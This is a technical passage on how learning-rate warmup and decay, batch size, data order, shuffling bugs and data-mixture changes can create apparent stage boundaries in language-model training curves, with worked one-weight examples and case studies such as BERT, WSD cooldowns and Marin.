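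Curvature can also change direction early in training without warmup. Alimisis and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter language model with plain gradient descent, using several constant learning rates and two kinds of initialization. In every case, the curvature fell and then began to rise at the same loss, after about 20% of the total loss reduction. This is good evidence that the loss geometry has a boundary that no schedule imposed, but it doesn't show that the network began to compute anything new. Their theory does not cover Adam. Rerunning training with a different warmup length could show whether such a turn stays at the same loss or moves with the end of warmup.

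### A control on the grammar transition in BERT

Chen and colleagues asked whether changes in step size could explain the steep loss drop in their BERT runs between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. They trained with AdamW, raising the learning rate to $10^{-4}$ over the first 10,000 steps and then lowering it linearly. If the decay was set to reach zero at the planned end of one million steps, the rate fell by only about 1% during the drop, so neither warmup nor decay changed it abruptly then.

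Adam's steps can lengthen while the learning rate stays the same, and a burst of long steps would make a gradual change look abrupt when plotted against training time. Chen and colleagues therefore plotted the loss, the parsing score and the grammar score against three other measures of progress: the size of the weights (the weight norm), their distance from the initial weights, and the length of the path they had travelled. The transitions remained abrupt on all three.

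If the weights had covered as much distance in those 10,000 steps as in 50,000 ordinary ones, the drop would have been five times as wide on the path-length axis and might have looked gradual. The weight norm is an especially hard test because it turned upward at the capabilities onset. Plotting against it therefore stretches whatever follows, but the rise in the grammar score still looked abrupt.

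So the control rules out the bend at the end of warmup as the source of this transition, and makes it unlikely to be only a burst of movement. One weakness is that Chen and colleagues could only approximate the path length, by adding up the straight-line distances between saved checkpoints. If the weights swung back and forth between two checkpoints, most of that movement is missing from the total.

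Because the control replots the original three runs, it also can't show what would have happened under a different schedule. Chen and colleagues acknowledge more broadly that abrupt transitions may result largely from poorly chosen hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that the experimenter fixes in advance) and might vanish with a better architecture or optimizer. Warmup length is one of these hyperparameters. The swapped runs of Topollai and Choromanska show that warmup can affect training after it ends, so the loss drop could still depend on warmup even though it came 10,000 steps later.

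The argument from timing does not apply to another boundary in the same study. When Chen and colleagues suppressed attention to syntactic neighbours, the loss turned downward at about 6,000 steps, which they call the alternative strategy onset. This was in the middle of the warmup, and a rising learning rate by itself makes a loss curve steepen. Around the same time, however, the model got better at filling in hidden words from long stretches of context, and then from successively shorter ones. This is separate evidence that the model was learning something, because a rising learning rate alone would not obviously produce such a sequence. The warmup may still have had a large influence on when the onset occurred.

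A rerun with a 20,000-step warmup would test both boundaries. Under the simple model, the onset at 6,000 steps corresponds to 1,800 full-rate steps and would move to about 8,500, while the start of the main drop, at 20,000 steps, corresponds to 15,000 full-rate steps and would move to 25,000. A bend caused by the end of warmup would appear at 20,000. Because the model is rough, especially for AdamW, a somewhat different shift would be weaker evidence against either boundary than an onset that moved with the end of warmup.

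Lengthening the warmup is safer than shortening it. Topollai and Choromanska found that the shortest workable warmup is longer for higher peak rates, larger models and smaller batches. Even when training stays stable, a short warmup can make the run hard to interpret. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), warmups of 1–5% of training left noisy loss curves, while 10% gave noticeably smoother ones. *Taming Curvature* (2026) describes another way to stabilize early training, by changing the architecture gradually to limit curvature instead of relying on the learning rate alone. Its models trained stably at peak rates where the unmodified ones did not. As a control for warmup, however, this method could impose stage boundaries of its own, because the growing architecture is itself a schedule.

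## Learning-rate decay and batch-size increases

Lowering the learning rate often makes the loss fall within a few hundred steps. The drop stands out because decay usually comes late in a run, when the loss has been nearly flat for a long time. Part of the drop can come from removing noise that had hidden earlier progress, and part from learning that the higher rate had prevented. Raising the batch size can have much the same effect because it reduces gradient noise.

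### A drop that noise alone produces

Suppose the loss depends on a single weight $x$ as $\tfrac{1}{2}hx^2$. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plain update rule with a new random batch at each step, sees the true gradient $hx$ plus a random error $\xi$ with mean zero and variance $s^2$:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta h)\,x_t - \eta\,\xi_t$$

The first term pulls the weight toward the minimum and the second kicks it away. After a while the two balance, and the variance $V$ of $x$ stops changing. Then $V = (1-\eta h)^2V + \eta^2s^2$, which gives $V = \eta s^2 / (h(2-\eta h))$. The average loss above the minimum is $\tfrac{1}{2}hV$, or

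$$\text{excess loss} = \frac{\eta\, s^2}{2(2-\eta h)}$$

The table uses $h = s = 1$. The time constant is the time in which the distance to the final loss shrinks by a factor of $e$.

| Setting | Settled excess loss | Time constant in steps | Time constant in old-size batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate 0.1 | 0.026 | 5 | 5 |
| Rate 0.01 | 0.0025 | 50 | 50 |
| Rate 0.1, batch ten times larger | 0.0026 | 5 | 47 |

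At a learning rate of 0.1, the loss hovers about 0.026 above its minimum until the rate changes. Cutting the rate to 0.01 removes nine tenths of that gap within a couple of hundred steps. The weight scatters around the same minimum before and after the cut, only more narrowly afterward.

An excess of 0.026 is small, but every noisy direction in weight space adds its own. When $\eta h$ is small, the excess is about $\eta s^2/4$ regardless of curvature, because the weight stays closer to the minimum in a steeper direction but the loss rises faster with distance. Over millions of weights, these amounts can add up to a large drop in loss.

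Curvature determines how fast the loss drops after a learning-rate cut. The time constant is about $1/(2\eta h)$ steps, which is 5,000 steps for a direction with curvature $h = 0.01$ at a learning rate of 0.01. A single cut therefore produces a fast drop from the high-curvature directions, followed by a slow decline from the low-curvature ones. Someone reading the loss curve could count two stages even though the learning rate changed only once.

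Language-model schedules usually lower the learning rate gradually, and the loss then follows the schedule. Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, trained a model with 210 million weights for 26,400 steps. From that checkpoint they ran several *cooldowns*, final periods of decay, each lowering the rate to zero over 6,600 steps along a different curve. Perplexity on held-out text (the exponential of the loss) followed the shape of each curve. The rate falls to half its peak after 1,650 steps on the curve $1-\sqrt{x}$, where $x$ is the fraction of the cooldown completed, and after about 4,670 steps on $1-x^2$. If perplexity tracks the rate closely, a rule that marks the middle of the drop would place its boundary about 3,000 steps later in the $1-x^2$ run, although both runs began the cooldown with identical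 weights.

Plotting the loss against cumulative learning rate straightens the bend that warmup causes, but it makes a decay artifact worse. In the one-weight model, 50 steps after the cut add as much to the cumulative rate as 5 steps before it, so the drop looks ten times as steep on that axis.

### Batch-size increases

Averaging the gradient over ten times as many examples divides $s^2$ by ten, which leaves almost the same excess loss as a tenfold cut in the learning rate (last row of the table). The loss drops in a tenth as many steps, but each step uses ten times the data, so the two drops nearly coincide when loss is plotted against training tokens. To rule out the schedule, a researcher therefore has to check that the batch size was constant as well as the learning rate.

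Batch-size changes are harder to interpret in practice because experimenters often adjust other settings at the same time. Dremov and colleagues increased the batch size up to tenfold during cooldown while keeping the total number of tokens the same. They also raised the learning rate at the start of the cooldown, roughly by the square root of the batch-size increase, which restores some of the noise that larger batches remove.

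The outcome also depended on AdamW's running averages, which span a set number of steps and so cover more tokens when batches are larger. Larger batches gave worse perplexity when Dremov and colleagues shortened the averages to cover the same number of tokens as before, but substantially better perplexity when they left the settings alone. Increasing the batch size under AdamW can thus change the noise, the number of updates per token and the number of tokens the averages cover. If a control run matches only the noise, the other two changes could still have caused a boundary.

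### The river valley

The one-weight model has nowhere to go except its minimum. Wen and colleagues add a direction in which the network keeps improving. A point lies on their *river* if the gradient there points along the flattest direction of the loss surface, and the other directions are steep walls. Their simplest example is the loss $\gamma x^2/2 - y$, where $x$ is the distance from the river and $y$ the distance travelled downstream. For SGD in a valley with a straight river, they prove that the expected loss is approximately

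$$\mathbb{E}[L(w_t)] \approx R\Big(\sum_{i\le t}\eta_i\Big) + C\,\eta_t$$

Here $R$ is the loss on the river after the weights have moved that far along it, and $C$ grows with the noise and the number of steep directions. Progress along the river depends on all the learning rates so far, but the loss added by bouncing depends only on the current one.

We can see the effect on a loss curve by giving the river a slope of 0.01, so that the loss along it falls by $0.0001\,\eta$ per step, and keeping the wall from the one-weight model. We measure the loss relative to the point on the river where training starts. After 2,000 steps at a rate of 0.1, moving along the river has lowered the loss by 0.020 and bouncing adds 0.026, so the loss is +0.006. For a run at 0.01, the river has lowered the loss by only 0.002 and bouncing adds 0.0025, so the loss is +0.0005 and this run looks better. If the first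 run's rate is then cut to 0.01, its loss is about −0.017 by step 2,200, far below the other run's. Moving along the river lowered its loss by only 0.0002 in those 200 steps, and the rest of its lead comes from progress it made before the cut.

Real loss curves have this shape under a *warmup-stable-decay* (WSD) schedule, which raises the learning rate, holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it at the end. Developers like the schedule because they can prolong the constant period indefinitely and run a short decay whenever they want a finished model. Wen and colleagues report that during the constant period the loss stays above that of a run with a smoothly falling rate, then drops below it during decay. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) extends the observation to a small convolutional image network, so the pattern isn't limited to transformers.

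Their more direct evidence is a *fork*, in which two continuations start from one checkpoint and differ in a single factor. They trained a 124-million-weight GPT-2 model on web text for 20 billion tokens, then continued for 5 billion more, once at the same constant learning rate and once with decay. For each continuation, they measured the loss at points on the straight line in weight space between the 20-billion-token and 25-billion-token checkpoints. Between the two constant-rate checkpoints the loss dipped and rose again, as it would between points on opposite walls of a valley. Along the decay branch it fell smoothly from one end to the other. These results are consistent with a river valley but don't establish one, because they come from one small model and only one line for each continuation through a space of 124 million dimensions.

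Dremov and colleagues plotted the loss over a plane rather than along a line. One axis ran from the checkpoint before cooldown to the final model, and the other followed ten optimizer steps from the point under study. The plots showed a valley at the start of cooldown, a fainter one in the middle, and only a basin by the end. The loss is expected to fall along the first axis because that axis ends at the trained model, so the walls along the second axis are more informative.

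They also compared each new gradient with the optimizer's running average of past ones. The alignment was negative when cooldown began and rose to slightly positive. In the one-weight model, successive gradients are also negatively correlated at a high learning rate, because noise pushes the weight one way and the next gradient pulls it back. The correlation is about −0.05 at a rate of 0.1 and about −0.005 once the weight has settled at a rate of 0.01.

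### Averaging the weights as a check

If decay only removes bouncing, averaging checkpoints from a constant-rate run should remove it too. Averaging $n$ independent positions of the bouncing weight divides its variance by $n$, so the average of ten well-separated checkpoints at a rate of 0.1 has an excess loss of about 0.0026, close to the result of the tenfold cut. If the averaged checkpoints show the same drop in loss as the decayed run, the progress was already present before the decay.

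Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *WSM* how averaging checkpoints corresponds to decaying the learning rate. Each checkpoint is the starting point plus all the updates since, so early updates appear in more of the averaged checkpoints than late ones. With four checkpoints weighted equally, the updates between the first and second count at 3/4 strength, the next group at 1/2 and the last at 1/4, which is a linear decay. The correspondence is approximate because in a real decay the later gradients are computed at weights that fluctuate less, whereas in the average they come from weights still training at the full rate. The derivation also ignores the optimizer's memory of past gradients.

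They tested it on Ling-mini, a language model with 16.3 billion weights. From a checkpoint at 10.2 trillion tokens, they ran two branches of 400 billion tokens on the same high-quality data. One branch lowered the learning rate. The other kept it constant, and they averaged its recent checkpoints. The averaged model scored 63.95 across their benchmarks and the decayed model 62.67. Both scores come from the best checkpoint of each branch, and the averaged model was also selected from several window lengths, so I think averaging at least matched decay, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

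That experiment doesn't show when the progress happened, because the constant-rate branch kept learning for up to 400 billion tokens before the averaging. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on a large language model trained on 25 trillion tokens, gives better evidence about the timing. Its developers averaged checkpoints in sliding windows of 125 to 500 billion tokens throughout the run. While the learning rate was constant, the averaged models scored 2 to 4 points higher than the individual checkpoints across 12 benchmarks. The gap shrank as the rate decayed over the final 5 trillion tokens, and by the end the two curves largely coincided. A plot of only the individual checkpoints would therefore show a gain during decay that averaging could have produced much earlier.

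The check on a reported boundary works best when the averaged checkpoints were saved before the learning rate began to fall, and the average is scored on a fixed validation set or on the ability in question. The window shouldn't be too wide, because an average over many steps lies at about the middle of the path the weights have taken and so lags behind the latest weights. If that path curves, the average can also land at a point with higher loss. A failure to reproduce the drop is therefore weaker evidence than a success.

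Even when averaging reveals an ability, the run may never have reached the averaged weights, and an ability that appears only in the average was not usable at any of the checkpoints that went into it. For someone auditing one saved model, the decay did change what that model could do.

Averaging models also can't replace the progress made by longer training. Dremov and colleagues ran four cooldowns from one checkpoint, each on different data, and averaged the four final models. The average performed better than the individual models but worse than a single longer run on all the same data.

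### What the network learns during decay

In a quadratic loss, noise doesn't affect the average position of the weights, so a decay can only reveal progress already made. Real losses aren't quadratic, so noise can determine what the network is able to learn. In the one-weight model, the weight's standard deviation is 0.23 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.07 at 0.01. Suppose the loss surface has an extra dip only 0.1 wide. The weight keeps jumping over it at the higher rate but can settle inside after the cut. This is roughly the situation in the patch experiment of Li, Wei and Ma, where a network with a large learning rate learned the memorizable patch only after the rate fell. Averaging the earlier checkpoints may not find such a dip, because the weights had never been drawn to it.

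Wen and colleagues also give evidence that decay favours particular content. They built an artificial language of cities and residents' names, in which some cities have almost only one name and others many. A simple table of scores, one per city and name, learns to predict the name. They prove that the sharpness of the loss for a city, summed over all directions at the minimum, equals the uncertainty of its names:

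$$U = 1 - \sum_j P_j^2$$

where $P_j$ is the share of residents with name $j$. A city where 95% have one name and 5% another has $U = 0.095$, and a city with ten equally common names has $U = 0.9$. Uncertain cities form the steep walls, and predictable ones the river.

This small model reproduced the flat stretch and sudden drop of the WSD curve. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 on the same facts written as sentences, once at a constant rate and once with decay, and compared the loss on each city's names. The decayed run had a larger advantage on cities with more uncertain names (rank correlation 0.388) and did slightly worse on the predictable cities. They conclude that the constant period is better for learning predictable tokens and the decay period for uncertain ones.

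The correlation is moderate, and uncertainty accounts for only about 15% of the variation in rank. The correlation could also arise without new learning. In the table of scores, the gradient noise for a city at the minimum, summed over directions, is again $U$. By the formula for the one-weight model, bouncing adds about nine times as much loss for the ten-name city as for the predictable one, so removing it should help the uncertain cities most even if the average weights gave the right probabilities for them all along. Averaging the constant-rate checkpoints and scoring the two kinds of city separately would distinguish this explanation from new learning.

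Other results from Wen and colleagues show that the low-rate period has lasting effects. In one comparison, they raised the rate again after a decay and continued from the decayed weights instead of rolling back to the checkpoint before the decay. For models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights trained on about 200 billion tokens, this gave lower loss than rolling back for the same total computation, so some effects of the decay persisted after the return to a high rate. In another comparison, they continued training two 600-million-weight models that had reached similar loss, one through a constant rate followed by a short decay and the other through a long, smooth decline. The first was consistently the better starting point. Networks with about the same loss after decay can therefore differ in how well they learn afterwards.

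Several recent experiments compare decayed and undecayed runs across many settings, and they mostly fit the account in which decay reveals earlier gains:

- Topollai and Choromanska took runs with different warmup lengths and forked each into 5,000 steps of linear decay. The decay mostly preserved the ranking of the runs. Where it changed the order, at intermediate forks and high peak rates, it favoured longer warmups.
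- *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studies models that generate text by restoring corrupted tokens. Decay improved the loss by a nearly constant 2.45%, including in models with 3 and 10 billion weights, and did not move the best learning rate or batch size.
- *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares a 135-million-weight model trained with weight decay to one trained without it. Weight decay keeps the weights small, so each update is larger relative to them. With decay over the last 10% of the run, the model with weight decay still had the higher loss at the end. With decay over the last 30%, it overtook the other.

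The last result shows that the absence of a stage boundary can also mislead. A researcher who had seen only the shorter decay would have concluded that the extra learning never took place.

A constant percentage improvement in the loss could still mask an ability that forms during decay, so scores on individual tasks are more useful here. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports scores for a 72-billion-parameter language model just before and after a final training phase of 14.2 billion tokens. Scores on six of the seven benchmarks changed by less than one point, and some fell, while MMLU, a broad exam of factual and professional knowledge, rose from 62.5 to 67.1. The developers also meant the phase to prepare the model for later fine-tuning, so the falling learning rate may not be the only cause of these changes.

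Larger jumps come from cooldowns that also changed the data. The 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model went from 38% to 98% on a colour-copying task, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) names the new data mixture as the likely cause of such jumps. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, reports changing the learning rate, the data and the length of the input texts together, and says that the loss curve can't separate their effects.

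During a learning-rate cooldown, Dremov and colleagues trained a linear predictor on each layer's output every 1,000 steps to measure how well it could predict the next token. The predictors improved at every depth, and those on the final layers improved most. Dremov and colleagues say that the experiment led to no useful conclusions, and they list the mechanistic changes during cooldown as an open question. One would expect next-token prediction to improve at each layer whether the network had formed new features or only made existing ones less noisy.

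### Critical learning periods at a fixed rate

Learning-rate decay can also create a boundary after which a network can no longer learn some things. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained an image classifier on blurred CIFAR-10 images, then on clear ones for another 160 epochs. If the blur lasted longer than about 40 to 60 epochs, the network never recovered, and its final error was up to three times that of a network trained on clear images throughout. A 40-epoch blur did the most harm around epoch 30 and little once performance had levelled off. They called this window a critical period, after the period in early life when a cataract can permanently impair an animal's sight.

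The learning rate started at 0.05 and fell by 3% per epoch. A network that got clear images at epoch 100 had to relearn at about 0.0024, a twentieth of the starting rate, so the window for recovery might close only because the updates had become too small.

Achille and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment at a fixed rate of 0.001. The critical period still appeared, with a similar shape on a longer time scale. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports similarly shaped periods in networks with two inputs, at a fixed rate of 0.0005. A critical period therefore does not require a falling learning rate.

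Both fixed rates are low, though, so these networks never had a high rate to help them recover. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, replicated the effect on a standard image network, then found that resetting the learning rate to its starting value when the blur ended nearly closed the gap. In a variant where the early period used only 1,000 clear images, the reset closed it completely. Higher restart rates gave better recovery, and restarting below the scheduled rate made the damage worse.

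Together, these results support a real window of plasticity, which also appears in a fixed-rate run, but they don't support the claim that the loss of plasticity is permanent. How much a network can recover depends on the learning rate that follows, so anyone who dates the loss to a particular epoch should say which learning-rate schedule they assume after it.

### Curvature, LLC estimates and other measures across a decay

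Learning-rate decay changes measures of the loss surface even when the network learns nothing new. Cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the stability limit on curvature, $2/\eta$, from 20 to 200. If the limit had been holding the curvature down, the curvature can then rise, as Kalra and colleagues saw in their language models when the rate decayed.

A fork is the right way to test whether decay causes the rise. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) describes one on SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights. Two branches ran for 2,000 steps from the same late checkpoint, one at a constant learning rate and the other with a linear decay to zero starting at step 1,000. The researchers caution that 2,000 steps are probably too few to track curvature reliably and that a substitute dataset may have distorted the run. Even this short experiment took more than 50 hours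 on four GPUs, which helps explain why such controls are rare.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) has a different problem, because it is defined at a minimum and a checkpoint saved at a high learning rate sits above the minimum. The one-weight model has a true LLC of 1/2. Suppose the sampling estimator uses a multiplying constant of 100, and its random walks settle around the minimum with an average loss of 0.005. For a checkpoint exactly at the minimum, the estimate is 100 × 0.005 = 0.5, which is correct.

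A checkpoint saved at a learning rate of 0.1 has an average loss of 0.026, so the LLC estimate averages 100 × (0.005 − 0.026), or about −2.1. At a learning rate of 0.01, it averages about +0.25. The estimate would therefore jump at the learning-rate cut even though the valley is the same before and after. The estimator's restoring force reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

Hoogland and colleagues trained their language model at a constant learning rate, so no such jump can have affected it. In a run with decay, a researcher could check whether the jump remains when the LLC is estimated at averaged weights, or after training briefly from each checkpoint at a low learning rate.

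A spurious stage boundary can also appear when weight statistics stop changing. During training of the language model K2-V2 (2025), the overall size of the weights stopped changing once the learning rate fell below $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$. The model's developers suspect that the updates had become too small for the numerical precision. A method that assigns stages from weight statistics, such as the hidden Markov model of Hu and colleagues, could label this plateau as a final, settled stage even if the updates were just too small to register.

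Other measures may not reflect the effect of decay at all. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) varied how far the learning rate fell at the end of training. Stopping at a higher rate consistently gave a higher loss, but neither the similarity between the network's internal representations nor the evenness of its output matrix reliably tracked the difference.

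## Data order and changes of data mixture

The training loss is the loss of the current weights on the current batch. A learning-rate schedule affects it through the weights, but the data can shift it even when the weights barely change. This can happen when examples repeat, poor shuffling groups similar texts together, or developers switch to a different mixture of sources.

### Repeated passes over the data

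Small models often train for many epochs. In *The Epochal Sawtooth Phenomenon*, Liu and Ma (2024) describe a pattern that many practitioners had noticed in such runs: the training loss drops sharply at the start of each epoch, then rises slowly until the next, though it falls overall. They reproduced the pattern with two small versions of BERT, one trained on 269 megabytes of Wikipedia text and the other on 11 megabytes, using Adam and reshuffling the data after every epoch.

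Much of the pattern arises because the program records the loss on a batch before training on that batch. The benefit of training on an example therefore shows up only when the example returns in the next epoch, and by then some of the benefit has faded. How much has faded depends on how long ago the network last trained on the example.

Consider an example that comes a fraction $u$ of the way through the new epoch. Reshuffling made its position in the previous epoch random, so the gap lies anywhere between $u$ and $1+u$ epochs. The average gap is half an epoch at the start of an epoch and one and a half at the end. Suppose that training on an example lowers its loss by 0.3, and that this benefit shrinks by a factor of $e$ with every epoch that passes. The average benefit still left is

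$$0.3\,(1-e^{-1})\,e^{-u}$$

which is 0.19 at the start of an epoch and 0.07 at the end. The logged loss therefore climbs by 0.12 during each epoch and drops by the same amount at the next boundary, although nothing new happens in the network there.

This simple model also predicts a flat loss when every epoch uses the same order, because the gap is then always exactly one epoch. The loss should also be flat if each batch is drawn at random from the whole dataset (sampling with replacement), because then no step differs from any other. Liu and Ma ran both controls. The sawtooth almost disappeared when they stopped reshuffling and disappeared completely when they sampled with replacement.

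Their own explanation puts more emphasis on the epoch boundary itself. The last few batches of one epoch and the first few of the next can share examples, so successive gradients are similar and Adam's running average of them is large. The network then learns the first batches of the epoch better than the rest. They did measure a larger running average at the start of each epoch. But two batches of size $B$ from a dataset of $N$ examples share only $B^2/N$ examples on average, which is 0.016 for batches of 128 and a dataset of a million. In a large dataset, the shorter average gap between repeats probably matters more than immediate repeats.

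Adam divides its running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, and $\beta_2$ sets how far back the second average reaches: about a thousand steps at 0.999 and about five at 0.8. Lowering $\beta_2$ from 0.999 to 0.8 made the sawtooth larger and curved the slow rise, which had looked straight. Dividing by the second average rescales each weight's update separately, so it also changes the direction of the overall update. Liu and Ma compared these updates with the gradient of a later batch in the same epoch. Except when $\beta_2$ was very close to 0 or 1, an update that helped the current batch raised the loss on the later one. Larger models had a stronger sawtooth. Changing $\beta_1$, which controls the average of the gradient itself, made no noticeable difference.

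Liu and Ma then replaced the network with 10,000 random quadratic functions of 10,000 variables. Each function depends on a single variable, chosen at random, and serves as one training example. About 63% of the functions share their variable with at least one other, so fitting one can undo part of the fit to another. The sawtooth appeared when they reshuffled the functions every epoch and disappeared when they kept the order fixed or sampled with replacement. It grew much larger when they reversed the order every epoch, so that the last functions of one pass came first in the next.

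This problem has no features to discover or abilities to acquire, so a drop in training loss at an epoch boundary is not evidence of either. The replication is weaker as an explanation of BERT's sawtooth. It did not reproduce the bend in the rise at low $\beta_2$, its sawtooth depended on $\beta_1$ while BERT's did not, and Liu and Ma say they can't definitively explain why sampling with replacement removes the pattern.

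The loss on held-out data is a useful check on a boundary at a multiple of $N/B$ steps, because the model never trains on that data. Language models train on most of their web text only once, but they repeat smaller sources, and fine-tuning often runs for several epochs. Marin, an open project that publishes its training records, saw the loss drop abruptly at each new epoch when it fine-tuned two other groups' models. At first the drops did not appear when it fine-tuned its own 8-billion-parameter model with the same pipeline, so their size depends on the model as well as on data order.

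### A shuffle that left order in the data

Marin's 32-billion-weight model began a 32,000-step cooldown after 160,000 steps. The learning rate fell linearly, and the training data became 70% web text from the earlier mixture and 30% papers, mathematics, questions with answers and similar material. Near step 190,000 the training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, while the validation losses did not move. The developers had seen such shifts before when they changed the data mixture, but they had not changed it this time.

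They suspected the shuffle. A shuffle should visit every item exactly once in an order that looks random. Storing a random order for a huge dataset is expensive, so Marin's program computed each position when it needed it, with a *linear congruential* formula:

$$p(x) = (ax + b) \bmod N$$

Here $x$ counts the draws, $N$ is the number of items, and $a$ and $N$ have no common factor. With $N=10$, $a=3$ and $b=2$, the program reads items 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7, 0, 3, 6, 9. It reads each item once, but each one is three places after the one before it, wrapping from item 9 back to item 0.

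In a large dataset, a fixed stride can leave the original order almost intact. With a million items and a stride of 7, a batch of 8,192 draws comes from a span of 57,344 neighbouring items, about 6% of the dataset, and the first seventh of the draws runs from the beginning of the dataset to the end. If the files are ordered by website or quality, the network goes through that order seven times. A stride just below $N$ goes through the data backwards in the same way, and a stride just above $N/2$ alternates between two slowly moving places. Marin's program drew from each source separately, which kept the proportions of the sources constant, but the order within a source could still carry over into training.

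The replacement was a *Feistel* shuffle. It writes the item's number in binary and cuts it into a left half $L$ and a right half $R$. Each round computes

$$L' = R, \qquad R' = L \oplus F(R, k)$$

where $F$ is a scrambling function, $k$ is a key that differs from round to round, and $\oplus$ compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ. For four-bit numbers and $F = (3R+1) \bmod 4$, one round sends the neighbours 6, 7 and 8 to 10, 15 and 3. Several rounds with different keys scramble the numbers much more thoroughly. No two items can land on the same place, because anyone who knows the key can run a round backwards: $L'$ gives $R$, and $R' \oplus F(R,k)$ gives $L$.

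Marin went back to step 160,000 and repeated the cooldown with the same optimizer schedule and the Feistel shuffle. The shift in the training loss did not return, and all the validation losses were lower. But the developers also replaced a bundle of mathematical data that, in the first cooldown, had accidentally included test questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. At about step 174,000, they added a source of Python code.

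The contamination had lowered the GSM8K score. Marin's standard test marks calculations with special tags, but the leaked questions used a different format. Because the model had learned the leaked versions, it gave the tags a very low probability and scored about 22 points below the weakest of the models Marin compared it with. In the rerun, GSM8K rose from 54.7 to 69.1 and HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 29.3 to 42.7, but neither gain can be attributed to the shuffle.

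The same doubt may apply to the shift in the loss. The order of data within the much larger web sources is a likelier cause than repetition of the maths bundle. The bundle supplied 1.08% of the tokens in the first cooldown, or about 11.6 billion. The developers of OLMo 2, a family of language models with public data and checkpoints, made the bundle. Their report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), gives its size as 10.7 billion tokens. If Marin's copy was that size, the run began to repeat it near step 189,500, close to the shift. But for 1% of the tokens to move the overall loss by 0.01, the loss on the maths would have had to change by about 0.9. A rerun with only the shuffle changed would settle the matter.

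Either way, the stable validation losses are good evidence that the network did not change abruptly at step 190,000 and that a stage boundary there would be spurious.

### Planned changes of mixture

As in the earlier example of adding code to web text, a planned change of mixture can move the training loss of an unchanged network. In practice the weights move as well, and a formula separates the two effects. Let $p_k$ be the share of source $k$ in the training data and $L_k(w)$ the loss of a network with weights $w$ on that source. If the shares change from $p$ to $p'$ while the weights move from $w$ to $w'$, the training loss changes by

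$$\sum_k (p'_k - p_k)\,L_k(w) \;+\; \sum_k p'_k\,[L_k(w') - L_k(w)]$$

The first sum is the effect of changing the shares while the network stays the same. Only the second reflects learning or forgetting, and the two can have opposite signs. Suppose training switches from 70% web text and 30% mathematics to 40% web text and 60% mathematics, and the network soon gets slightly worse at both, perhaps because a switch often causes brief forgetting.

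| | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on web text | 2.10 | 2.20 |
| Loss on mathematics | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Training loss | 1.80 | 1.57 |
| Loss on a fixed 70/30 validation set | 1.80 | 1.89 |

The change in shares lowers the training loss by 0.30, and the forgetting raises it by 0.07. The training curve alone would show a sudden improvement of 0.23, even though the network had become worse at everything it was learning. A switch to harder data can likewise hide real progress. *OLMoE* (2024), a report on an earlier model in the same family as OLMo 2, notes that comparing training losses shows which dataset is easier to learn but not which gives the better model.

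A fixed validation set removes the first sum, but the average loss on it can still hide an improvement on one source and a decline on another, so researchers should also record the loss on each source.

A fixed evaluation set can also mislead if its formatting differs from that of the training data. Marin tracked the loss on c4en, a held-out collection of English web text, through its 8B run. The loss rose considerably during the first cooldown and fell a lot during the second. The developers think this happened because the web text in the first cooldown had a different format from c4en, but they did not test this explanation.

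They did investigate another case, from early in the run. When they lengthened the decay periods, c4en loss fell but the loss on several collections of social-media text jumped. Some of these texts ended with a space, which the training texts never did, and the longer decay let the model give those final spaces a lower probability. The jump reflected a real change in the network's predictions, but hardly one in how well it understood social media.

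### Runs in which several things changed at once

The Marin 8B run shows how hard it can be to assign a boundary to one cause. Its developers adapted the run as hardware, time and data allowed, and divided it into phases only afterwards.

| Phase | Trillions of tokens | Learning rate | Millions of tokens per step | Main data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel | 0–2.7 | 0.001, with short periodic decays | 4.2 | DCLM web text, some code and mathematics |
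| Ocelot | 2.7–3.78 | 0.0017, constant | 12.6 | Same as before |
| Jellyfish | 3.78–4.78 | Falls to 0.00017 | 12.6 | Filtered web text, papers, mathematics |
| Phoenix | 4.78–11.1 | Rises back to 0.0017 | 12.6 | Nemotron-CC web text, code |
| Starling | 11.1–12.75 | Falls to 0.000017 | 16.8 | 70% Nemotron-CC, 30% selected sources |

Each of the four boundaries has more than one candidate cause. The data changed at all but the first, where the developers tripled the batch size and raised the learning rate by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$ to match. (Their overview gives the batch increase as 50%, but the step sizes and the learning rate fit a tripling.) They also stopped the periodic decays and corrected a setting that governs how the model represents word positions. A brief loss spike followed, which they attributed to the corrected setting, but they did not test this explanation.

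The third boundary combines new data with rewarming. The developers raised the learning rate tenfold over 2,000 steps while training on a blend of the old and new mixtures. The loss jumped, as expected when the noise returns, and then settled slightly below its level before the first cooldown. The c4en loss also settled well below its earlier plateau, but the developers warn that this may only be because Nemotron-CC and c4en had similar preprocessing.

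One boundary within Starling is easier to interpret because only the learning-rate schedule changed. Towards the end of training, the developers stopped lowering the learning rate and held it constant for about 300 billion tokens. The loss curve became much flatter. This fits the account in which decay reveals earlier progress by removing noise, since that gain would end when the decay stops.

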